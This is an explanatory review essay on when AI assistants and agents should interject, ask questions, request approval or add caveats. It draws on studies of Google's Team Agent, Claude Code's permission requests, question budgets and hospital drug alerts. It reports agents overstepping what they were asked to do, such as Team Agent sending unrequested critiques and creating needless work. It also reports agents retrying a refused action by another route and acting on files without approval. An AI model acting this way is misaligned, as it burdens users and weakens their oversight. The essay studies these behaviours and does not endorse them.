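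The scenarios also leave out the main reason to accept unrequested help, that it might be good, because participants never saw an idea from ChatGPT or a page of the draft. People who use a real assistant can weigh brief discomfort against a solved problem, and many seem to decide in the assistant's favor, as most students did with the standard proactive version in the *Need Help?* experiment. The scenarios still provide some evidence about first impressions, which may determine whether people keep a feature on long enough to find out if it is useful.

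In both experiments, help arrived while people were doing their own work. A programmer who asks how to stop a crash has already admitted that she needs help, so an extra tip in the reply may threaten her less. But a remark about her variable names criticizes something she did not ask anyone to judge.

Harari and Amir propose wording that gives users more credit, such as offering ideas "to build on your draft" or praising their work before suggesting a change, but they did not test these proposals. Praise would also lengthen the message, and some people dislike praise from a machine, as Google found when it gave its employees an AI colleague.

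### Five months with an AI colleague

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, which Google placed for five months in the group chats, documents and code of more than 20 of its own teams. The agent answered requests but also acted unprompted. It reported bugs, commented on documents, suggested meetings and sent people private feedback on how they communicated.

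The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. They chose some who liked the agent and some who did not, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but they took no part in the interviews and saw only anonymous quotations.

Several people described advice that created work. The agent compared versions of documents, mistook the differences for errors, and left comments asking people to correct them. One participant recalled that developers arrived to a pile of notifications that "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports.

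Some of the harm was to relations between colleagues. When people debated an idea in a chat, the agent mistook the debate for a conflict and proposed a meeting. One participant pointed out that someone then had to decline a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted. Another noticed that when someone asked for help and the agent reacted first, other people assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing. An unhelpful reply can therefore deprive the user of help that a person would have given.

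The private feedback affected how freely people spoke. After the agent objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke, one participant was "freaked" out. Another felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid its complaints. Some moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent. One participant thought their team might be using the team chat less, but the researchers did not measure this.

The agent also did some of its best work when it acted unprompted. It found a bug by a route that one engineer thought no human would have tried. It persuaded two people who were filling a 1,500-member channel to move their discussion to a side thread, which a colleague might have found awkward to suggest. One participant was glad when it pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan. A manager thought an agent could usefully object to a manager's behavior when nobody on the team dared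 to.

These examples suggest that unrequested advice is most valuable when other people have not noticed the problem, lack the time to raise it, or fear the reaction. The agent did worst when the right response depended on something the team knew but had never written down, such as which document was out of date or which argument was friendly.

People's sense of ownership influenced how they judged the agent's mistakes. Those who felt they had chosen to try it tended to describe its failures as part of an experiment. A participant who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" objected to it interjecting at all. The developers gave each team a list to control whom the agent could message privately, but one person who received such messages did not remember anyone agreeing to them. A setting that an administrator controls may do little to make the rest of the team feel in control.

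One manager also wanted to keep some responsibilities for people so that they could improve, take on more and advance in their careers. Another participant welcomed having more time for strategy but worried about becoming dispensable if the agent gradually took over the critical parts of the job. These are predictions, and five months is too short to test them.

Several participants compared the agent with a new employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets more freedom after doing them well. One complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams start with tight limits on what an agent may do unprompted and relax them as it proves reliable.

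This is sensible, but it works less well for an agent than for a person because the agent's abilities are so uneven. One participant observed that it could be very good at debugging and still get every social norm wrong, which is rare in people. A team is usually right to trust a colleague's judgment after a month of good bug reports. The same record from an agent justifies letting it report more bugs, but is little reason to let it comment on how people talk to one another.

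## When do an assistant's check-ins and questions help, and when do they hinder?

An agent working on an assigned task has a better reason to speak up than one that volunteers tips, because it may need information only the user has. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to make the phone number optional at her shop's checkout, and the agent finds that her courier requires a number for deliveries abroad. It can ask her what to do about those orders or decide for itself.

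Asking a question may stall the job if the user is away from her desk. But if the agent guesses instead and is wrong, she has to notice the mistake, explain it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Which is worse depends mainly on how likely the agent is to guess wrong and how hard the mistake would be to fix.

Check-ins also differ in what they demand of the user:

| Check-in | Example | What the user has to do | Risk of leaving it out |
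|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Should foreign orders still require a phone number?" | Supply information | The agent builds the wrong thing |
| Request for confirmation | "May I run this command on the customer database?" | Judge a proposed action | The agent does something harmful |
| Progress report | "The form is finished and I'm testing it now." | Nothing | The user can't tell whether to wait or step in |

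An agent can keep working while it reports progress, but when it asks a question or requests permission, it usually has to stop unless it can work on another part of the job.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for these stops:

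| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops are unavoidable, since an agent can't guess a password. Others, such as asking the user to choose between two approaches, may involve decisions the agent could have made itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, but its data don't show how often.

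Independent data differ from Anthropic's figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, more often than it stopped to ask. The difference from Anthropic's figures surprised the researchers. Differences in users, time periods and classification methods could each contribute.

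Users pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance. That is plausible, but many of these complaints probably concern code that didn't work, which no question would have prevented. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds. When users can see the result that quickly, correcting a wrong guess may be no more trouble than answering a question. This is less true of the longest turns, which ran for almost an hour.

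Asking more often would help only if agents asked about the right things. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a tool for choosing questions, reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several versions of a program and asks about the points where they behave differently, but it asks many unnecessary questions.

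A question can also steer a user toward giving up too soon. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a long project in which a person and a coding agent tried to make low-level code run faster. The agent asked 35 multiple-choice questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current result. Every large improvement came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to a different part of the problem or challenged its claim to have reached a limit. This is only one project, but it suggests a check-in can set back the work even if it takes only a second to answer.

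### Putting a price on a question

Researchers usually measure the burden of an agent's questions by counting them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, argue that this treats a necessary question and a pointless one as equally costly. They propose a *user-attention cost* that also depends on how hard each question is to read and whether the agent needed to ask it:

user-attention cost = sum over all questions of [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

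Here *r* is the question's readability, from 0 to 20, and *v* is its value, from 0 to 10. A language model judge assigns both scores. It gives a high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. The judge doesn't see the user's reply, so it scores the question based on the information available to the agent when it asked.

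Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find some milk, and the agent asks whether it should be lactose-free. The question is clear, and only the shopper can answer it. If the judge gives it 16 for readability and 9 for value, its penalty is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 units. A muddled question about a price already on the product page might score 10 and 2, for a penalty of 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 units. Two questions as good as the first would have a combined penalty of 2.6 units, only slightly more than the single bad one.

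To test the formula, two annotators compared pairs of simulated conversations without seeing the scores. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher cost score more tiring 75 percent of the time, excluding ties. Question value alone predicted their choices almost as well, at 73.6 percent, while reading difficulty alone predicted about 57 percent, little better than chance. The annotators seem to have minded pointless questions much more than hard-to-read ones, so the formula probably gives reading difficulty too much weight.

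### What happens when agents may ask only a few questions

Zhang and colleagues then set an *interruption budget*, a limit on how many questions an agent could ask per task. They tested eight models, from Llama 3.3 to GPT-6 Astra, on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer. It began with a general request, such as "Find me milks & creams", and revealed details like package size or a price limit only when the agent asked. Security checks and confirmations that the company's rules required did not count toward the budget.

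The table gives averages across the eight models. Task reward is the benchmark's own score for completing the task, out of 100. The last row is an estimate from the paper's other figures.

| Questions allowed | Cut in user-attention cost | Task reward | Share of full reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
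| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| None | 100% | about 35.5 | about 72% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of full reward makes the question budgets look better than they are, because an agent that asks nothing already earns most of the reward. An agent limited to one question loses about half of what it could have gained by asking. But later questions tend to be worth less. Questions asked beyond a three-question budget earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost, about half the average for all questions.

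Limiting agents to three questions reduced the cost by more than a third, even though agents with no limit asked an average of only 2.84. Some conversations without a limit presumably ran well past three questions, and agents that know about a limit may hold back. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16 percent.

Some models gained much more from asking questions than others. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, whereas GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Setting the same limit on questions for every model would therefore be a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues valued each unit of attention at three points of reward, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

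### Checking a question against memory

A budget limits how many questions an agent can ask, but the agent can still waste them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step called *memory-guided review*. Before the agent sends an optional question, the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said, a summary of the task so far, and links to the evidence for that summary. The model can then approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already known or the agent can look it up.

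Having the model review its questions with the memory reduced user-attention cost by a further 13 percent at the same budgets, while average task reward fell slightly, from 44.7 to 43.9. The review removed 20 percent of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or lower for value, but only 5 percent of those scored 8 or higher. Without the memory, the model dropped good and bad questions alike.

But on the shopping tasks, the review sometimes wrongly treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences and blocked questions the agent should have asked. If a page lists a large carton, that doesn't mean the shopper wants one. A stricter rule for blocking questions largely fixed this in shopping but did not carry over to the retail tasks.

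Agents on the shopping tasks asked too little about what mattered. Each shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31 percent of them. The judge's scores don't reflect this problem because they cover only the questions an agent asks. An agent that asked one excellent question and then bought the wrong product could still get a perfect average for question value.

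### How far to trust the savings

Simulated customers answer immediately, and the formula has no term for delay, so a question that stalls a job for an hour counts the same as one the user answers in five seconds. This matters little in a live customer-service chat but a great deal for an agent that works alone for an afternoon. A message also uses only one unit of the budget no matter how many questions it contains, and the average message contained about two.

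The results also depend on how much information simulated users volunteer. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, memory-guided review raised task reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues say neither version is known to be more realistic.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 90 percent of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But it is an OpenAI model, as are four of the eight models it judged. A judge from another developer agreed with the annotators less often, and its judgments showed a smaller improvement in question value from memory-guided review. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations, so they could only estimate how tiring the questions were to answer.

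Question budgets worked less well on research tasks, where the simulated user held up to 20 clues and typically gave one per question. They reduced cost by only 16 percent and lowered reward by 3.1 points. A limit of two or three questions would be a poor rule for someone explaining a complicated problem, though it may suit someone returning a pair of shoes.

### Approving without reading

Requests for confirmation can become so frequent that people click "approve" without paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Claude Code used to ask by default before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

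Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so users might approve that many even if they read every request. An experiment gives better evidence that users often don't read them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

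The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and some may not have understood the command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands.

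Other evidence suggests that people often approve requests just to get rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

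Too many approval requests can therefore leave a user less safe than a few good ones. If the programmer is interrupted to approve 60 harmless commands in a morning, she may approve the 61st just as routinely, even though it deletes her customer records.

People seem to look harder at a request when there is more to decide. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the programmer can see if it has misunderstood the job, whereas a single command may look correct even if the whole approach is wrong. Users may also reject plans simply because they want changes, so closer attention may not explain the whole difference.

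Developers can reduce an agent's permission requests by running it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests by 84 percent. Developers can also let users approve a plan instead of each step. An "always allow" button reduces requests too, but it can give the agent much broader permission than the user meant to grant.

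Asking users to write their own permission rules in advance did poorly in one test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the 113 participants' own rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the agent's task than either alternative did. Rules can refer a decision back to the user when an action comes up, and users had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that got through.

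Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that agents not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only show that the user is tired. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. Otherwise, if a user refuses to let an agent delete a file with one command, the agent may try another, and the user has to refuse again.

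Some people also want to check an agent's work before it finishes. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at points during a task to a single confirmation at the end. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning together, watching the work, and reviewing it afterward. Only some of these methods require the agent to stop and ask.

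Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be watching and stepping in when something looks wrong rather than approving every step, though people who stay with the product for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

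### Progress reports in a car

The strongest evidence for speaking up during a job comes from a study of a voice assistant for cars. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, had 45 people sit in a mock-up of a car and give the assistant requests that took several steps, such as finding a contact's address and planning a route with a charging stop. Each person tried two versions:

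- One announced that it was planning, then stayed silent until it gave a full answer.
- The other reported its plans and results about every five seconds, both aloud and on a screen, and ended with a short summary.

Both versions took 26 seconds to finish shorter requests and 45 seconds to finish longer ones. Participants used each version while sitting in the stationary car and while doing a simple driving task, in which they clicked a mouse to stay in their lane.

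People rated the assistant that gave updates as faster, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and had a better experience. Task load fell by about 4 points out of 100, although the researchers had expected the updates to increase it. Most of this drop came from lower frustration, and ratings of mental demand did not change reliably.

This is consistent with the research on interruptions. Participants were waiting for something they had asked for, so the updates gave them information they already wanted, and they didn't have to reply. The silent version also gave all its information in one long answer, which several people found harder to take in. The study therefore supports progress reports during a short wait, but provides no evidence that people welcome extra questions or requests for approval.

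The researchers measured what people felt but not how well they stayed in their lane, so the results don't show that the updates were safe for drivers. They also didn't test a simple "still working on it" message, which might have provided some of the same reassurance. They caution that updates may interfere when they compete with the user's other activity, as could happen when a programmer is reading code while an agent keeps adding text beside it. They also doubt that the findings apply to agents that run for many minutes.

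In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates from a new assistant and fewer once it had proved reliable. They disagreed about whether it should give updates while they were listening to music or had passengers. They agreed that it should ask when a request was ambiguous, and most wanted it to check before doing something with serious consequences, such as sending an email, but many preferred it to choose a fast-food stop without asking.

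### What people do while an agent works

Many agent tasks take a minute or several. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily agent users about these short waits. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though this felt like wasted time and they found its running notes hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They couldn't predict how long the agent would take, so they didn't know what they had time to start.

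A person who does something else during such a wait has to keep checking on the first task, because the agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. One participant said, "your vigilance is everywhere." This differs from the laboratory interruptions, in which people left one task for another and then returned. An agent can therefore disrupt someone's work without sending a message, if she keeps checking whether it needs her input.

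Reliable notifications might help with this, but the researchers tried to make the wait more useful. They built Sidecar, a side panel that shows decisions the agent has made without asking, along with ideas the user might explore. The user can discuss these in the panel without affecting the agent's work. Sixteen people built small web tools or made short videos, once with Sidecar and once without.

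| During waits for the agent | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| How fragmented their attention felt (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| How much progress they felt they made (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The panel suggests that an agent can make a reasonable choice, show it to the user and carry on, instead of asking or silently guessing. The programmer's agent could note that it has kept the phone number compulsory for foreign orders. The job would continue even if she were at lunch, and she could correct the choice at once if she were watching. Six participants caught decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. This approach works best when a choice is easy to reverse, so it would be a bad way to handle an email to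 all her customers.

Participants rated their own progress, so the study doesn't show that they finished sooner or produced better work. They also had no real stake in the tasks, and five said that novelty affected how much they used the panel. Staying with the agent may not be an improvement for someone who would rather rest or answer an email.

The rise in mental demand was partly welcome, because people were thinking more about their task. But they also had to interpret the suggestions and work out how these related to what the agent was doing. They valued suggestions about their next step but found suggestions about later steps tiring. One participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead.

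## Do caveats, warnings and reminders justify the attention they take?

A caveat requires less of users than a question does because they can carry on without replying. So a developer who considers each caveat separately will usually decide that avoiding a possible harm is worth a few seconds of reading. But users see all the caveats, and how they treat later ones depends on what they learned from earlier ones.

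What a needless caveat costs depends on what it is for:

| Purpose | Example | Cost to a reader who didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a particular harm | "This command deletes the customer table, so back it up first." | Reading it, and perhaps checking whether it applies |
| Correct too much trust | "I can make mistakes, so check important facts." | Needless checking, or rejecting a correct answer |
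| Meet a legal duty | "You are talking to an AI." | Reading something she already knows |

A company can meet a legal duty by displaying a notice that nobody reads, but a warning about the customer table works only if the programmer notices it, believes it and makes the backup.

### Why people stop reading warnings

*Habituation* is the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people who live beside a railroad stop noticing the trains. Someone who keeps seeing warnings when nothing is wrong learns to skip them. Needless warnings therefore make her more likely to miss an important one, because she can't tell that it matters without reading it. In medicine this is called *alert fatigue*, and the approval fatigue of Claude Code users is closely related.

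Suppose a coding assistant gives a programmer 100 warnings a month, of which five matter, and she reads one in five. On average, she reads one that matters. The assistant's developer then cuts the warnings to 20, losing one of the important ones. If the programmer now reads half of them, she reads two that matter on average, so she is safer even though the assistant no longer warns her about everything. But this works only if people read a larger share of warnings when they see fewer.

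### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe by computer provide the best evidence on this, because the software records each warning and what the doctor did next. It compares a new prescription with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and displays an alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can change the prescription or *override* the alert and continue.

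Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average alert override rates between 46 and 96 percent. In most of the studies that judged the overrides, pharmacists or doctors checked a set of them against guidelines and the patient's records. They judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

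| What the alert was about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

(The review's text gives 27 percent as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, but its own table includes a study that found 12 percent.)

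Allergy alerts were the most consistently unnecessary. Doctors often overrode them because the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. Overrides of kidney alerts were more worrying, because doctors dismissed most of these alerts, sometimes wrongly. All five studies that examined patient harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

Override rates are only a rough measure of how many alerts were false alarms, because doctors may override an alert that was useful. One of the most common reasons they gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient, and some may have decided to do so because of the alert. Equally, a doctor who accepts an alert may have been about to correct the prescription anyway.

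*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software screened drug-interaction alerts to keep unimportant ones to a minimum. Doctors accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68 percent appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, doctors accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly dismissed 41 and wrongly dismissed 19. The true number of wrong dismissals could differ, because the reviewers sampled only overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

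Doctors and software makers show little sign of having solved the problem with time. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts, and notes that override rates have stayed high for 20 years.

### What happens when hospitals cut the number of alerts

*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76 percent of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the number and 55 percent admitted dismissing them unread. After the survey, the researchers removed two kinds of alert, for "powerful drugs" and for multiple prescriptions. This eliminated about 13,000 alerts a month and did not significantly change what physicians prescribed.

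This result supports removing warnings, since those 13,000 alerts apparently had very little effect. It doesn't show that physicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained. The researchers also compared prescriptions before and after the change rather than randomly assigning physicians to see fewer alerts, so another change at the same time could have hidden an effect.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research by Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient. The review also describes a medical center whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to show 75 percent fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version better. Even if the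 redesign kept every clinically significant alert, about two-thirds of the remaining alerts would still have been insignificant.

Making warnings less obtrusive can make people less likely to respond to them. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians were much more responsive to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts they could work around. The researchers therefore advise against turning off the interrupting alerts. They suggest repeating them less often instead, either by waiting longer after a clinician postpones one or by stopping after two or three attempts, since postponing alerts saved clinicians no time. Quiet side panels and fading tags work well for optional suggestions but may be a poor place for a warning that someone needs to see.

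### Do disclaimers change how people use AI advice?

A general disclaimer on an AI assistant is supposed to reduce *over-reliance*, which means following the assistant when it is wrong. A disclaimer can do this by making people trust all of the assistant's advice less, but then they will also reject some good advice. Researchers call the aim *appropriate reliance*, which means following the assistant when it is right and using one's own judgment when it is wrong.

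Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested the difference with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned good or bad advice. One group saw the advice plain, a second saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, a third saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got guidance without a direct answer.

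All these measures tended to reduce reliance on good advice along with bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Its advice to verify may have helped there because people can check a logical argument by rereading it, whereas they have no way to check a claim about hidden jellybeans. The version without direct answers helped people trust their own judgment on both tasks, but took them significantly longer.

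Participants got bad advice far more often than most users of a good assistant do, which affects whether a disclaimer is worthwhile. Suppose a disclaimer makes people reject one answer in ten, regardless of quality. If half of the assistant's answers are wrong, people reject five wrong answers and five right ones out of every 100. If only 2 percent are wrong, they reject about 49 right answers for each wrong one. A blanket disclaimer becomes harder to justify as assistants improve, unless the rare errors are very harmful.

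Stronger wording may not help. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay skeptical and check every piece of AI advice, while others received only information about the system. The instruction improved performance in one experiment, made no difference in another, and if anything made performance slightly worse in the other two.

Evidence on medical advice is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 short exchanges with a health chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The exchanges differed in accuracy, tone and disclaimer wording, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

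The study did find that people trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, so they were judging the content for themselves. But 36 percent thought an inaccurate piece of advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. Those people needed a warning, but a general statement that chatbots can be wrong would not have helped them identify which sentence to doubt.

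A disclaimer might even increase trust. One respondent in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey was small, and its measure is doubtful because people shown no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5.

### Medical disclaimers have become rare

Between February and April 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released since 2022 (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

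GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of its answers. The average was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. The decline was steepest for mental health, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had included a disclaimer in four out of five answers.

The trend is less clear for medical images. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four 2025 models, added disclaimers for 69 percent of chest X-rays and about 26 percent of mammograms and skin images, which would put the average for the four models at about 10 percent.

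These numbers don't show that assistants stopped warning people about their health, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. That advice is often the more useful caveat, since it tells the reader what to do. Their tests also ended before the current assistants existed, so they can't show whether the decline continued into 2026.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting them is sensible, and models were already more likely to include a disclaimer when an image showed signs of serious disease than when it was normal. But if every answer about a blister or a vitamin carries a disclaimer, readers will probably learn to skip it before they ask about chest pain. The models that interpreted images more accurately also added fewer disclaimers. The researchers find this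 worrying because an accurate model can still be wrong, but it also means that disclaimers disappeared first where readers were least likely to need them.

### Reminders during long conversations

Claude's break reminders are optional, but New York and California require some reminders from *companion chatbots*, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". The company must show it at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The full law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, discussing personal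 matters and asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". The law therefore adds a required interjection to chatbots that it defines partly by their unrequested questions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell any user who might reasonably mistake their chatbot for a person that it is not human. If the company knows that the user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

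Both laws exempt many work tools. New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The programmer's coding agent should therefore not need the notice. A general assistant might, because California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company markets it, as *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out.

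California is now replacing its three-hour rule with Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its new duties begin that July. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), chatbots that allow children will have to repeat the notice that they are AI "periodically" and provide usage reminders. They will also have to limit children by default to two hours per day and one hour per session, which is too short for a three-hour reminder to appear. Only a parent will be able to change these limits.

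New York is moving in the same direction. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from January the state will forbid certain behavior by companion chatbots with children, such as claiming to have emotions or a real relationship with them.

### Should chatbots have to say they are not human?

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores defends the reminders as useful interruptions. In *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores told Gothamist that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

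Public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not work and could do harm. In their opinion paper, summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they say a reminder tells people nothing new if they knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and may add to their distress if they are isolated. They accept that reminders could help in some situations if designers word and time them carefully. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026).

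Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers' overreliance on AI companions and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's view that these users don't lack information, but it doesn't refute Bores, who also assumes that people know the companion is artificial and relies on the interruption itself.

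A one-line notice is a weak interruption. In the laboratory, people resumed a task most easily after short interruptions that demanded little thought. A user can dismiss this notice in a second and return to a conversation that is still on the screen. A time limit seems more likely to end a long session, but it also restricts people who were doing no harm.

Reading a notice takes very little time. Someone who opens a companion app every day and takes two seconds to read New York's opening notice spends about 12 minutes a year on it. The more serious harms would be distress among lonely users, which nobody has measured well, and a habit of skipping the chatbot's notices, including one that refers a suicidal user to a crisis line.

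### Caveats that change a decision

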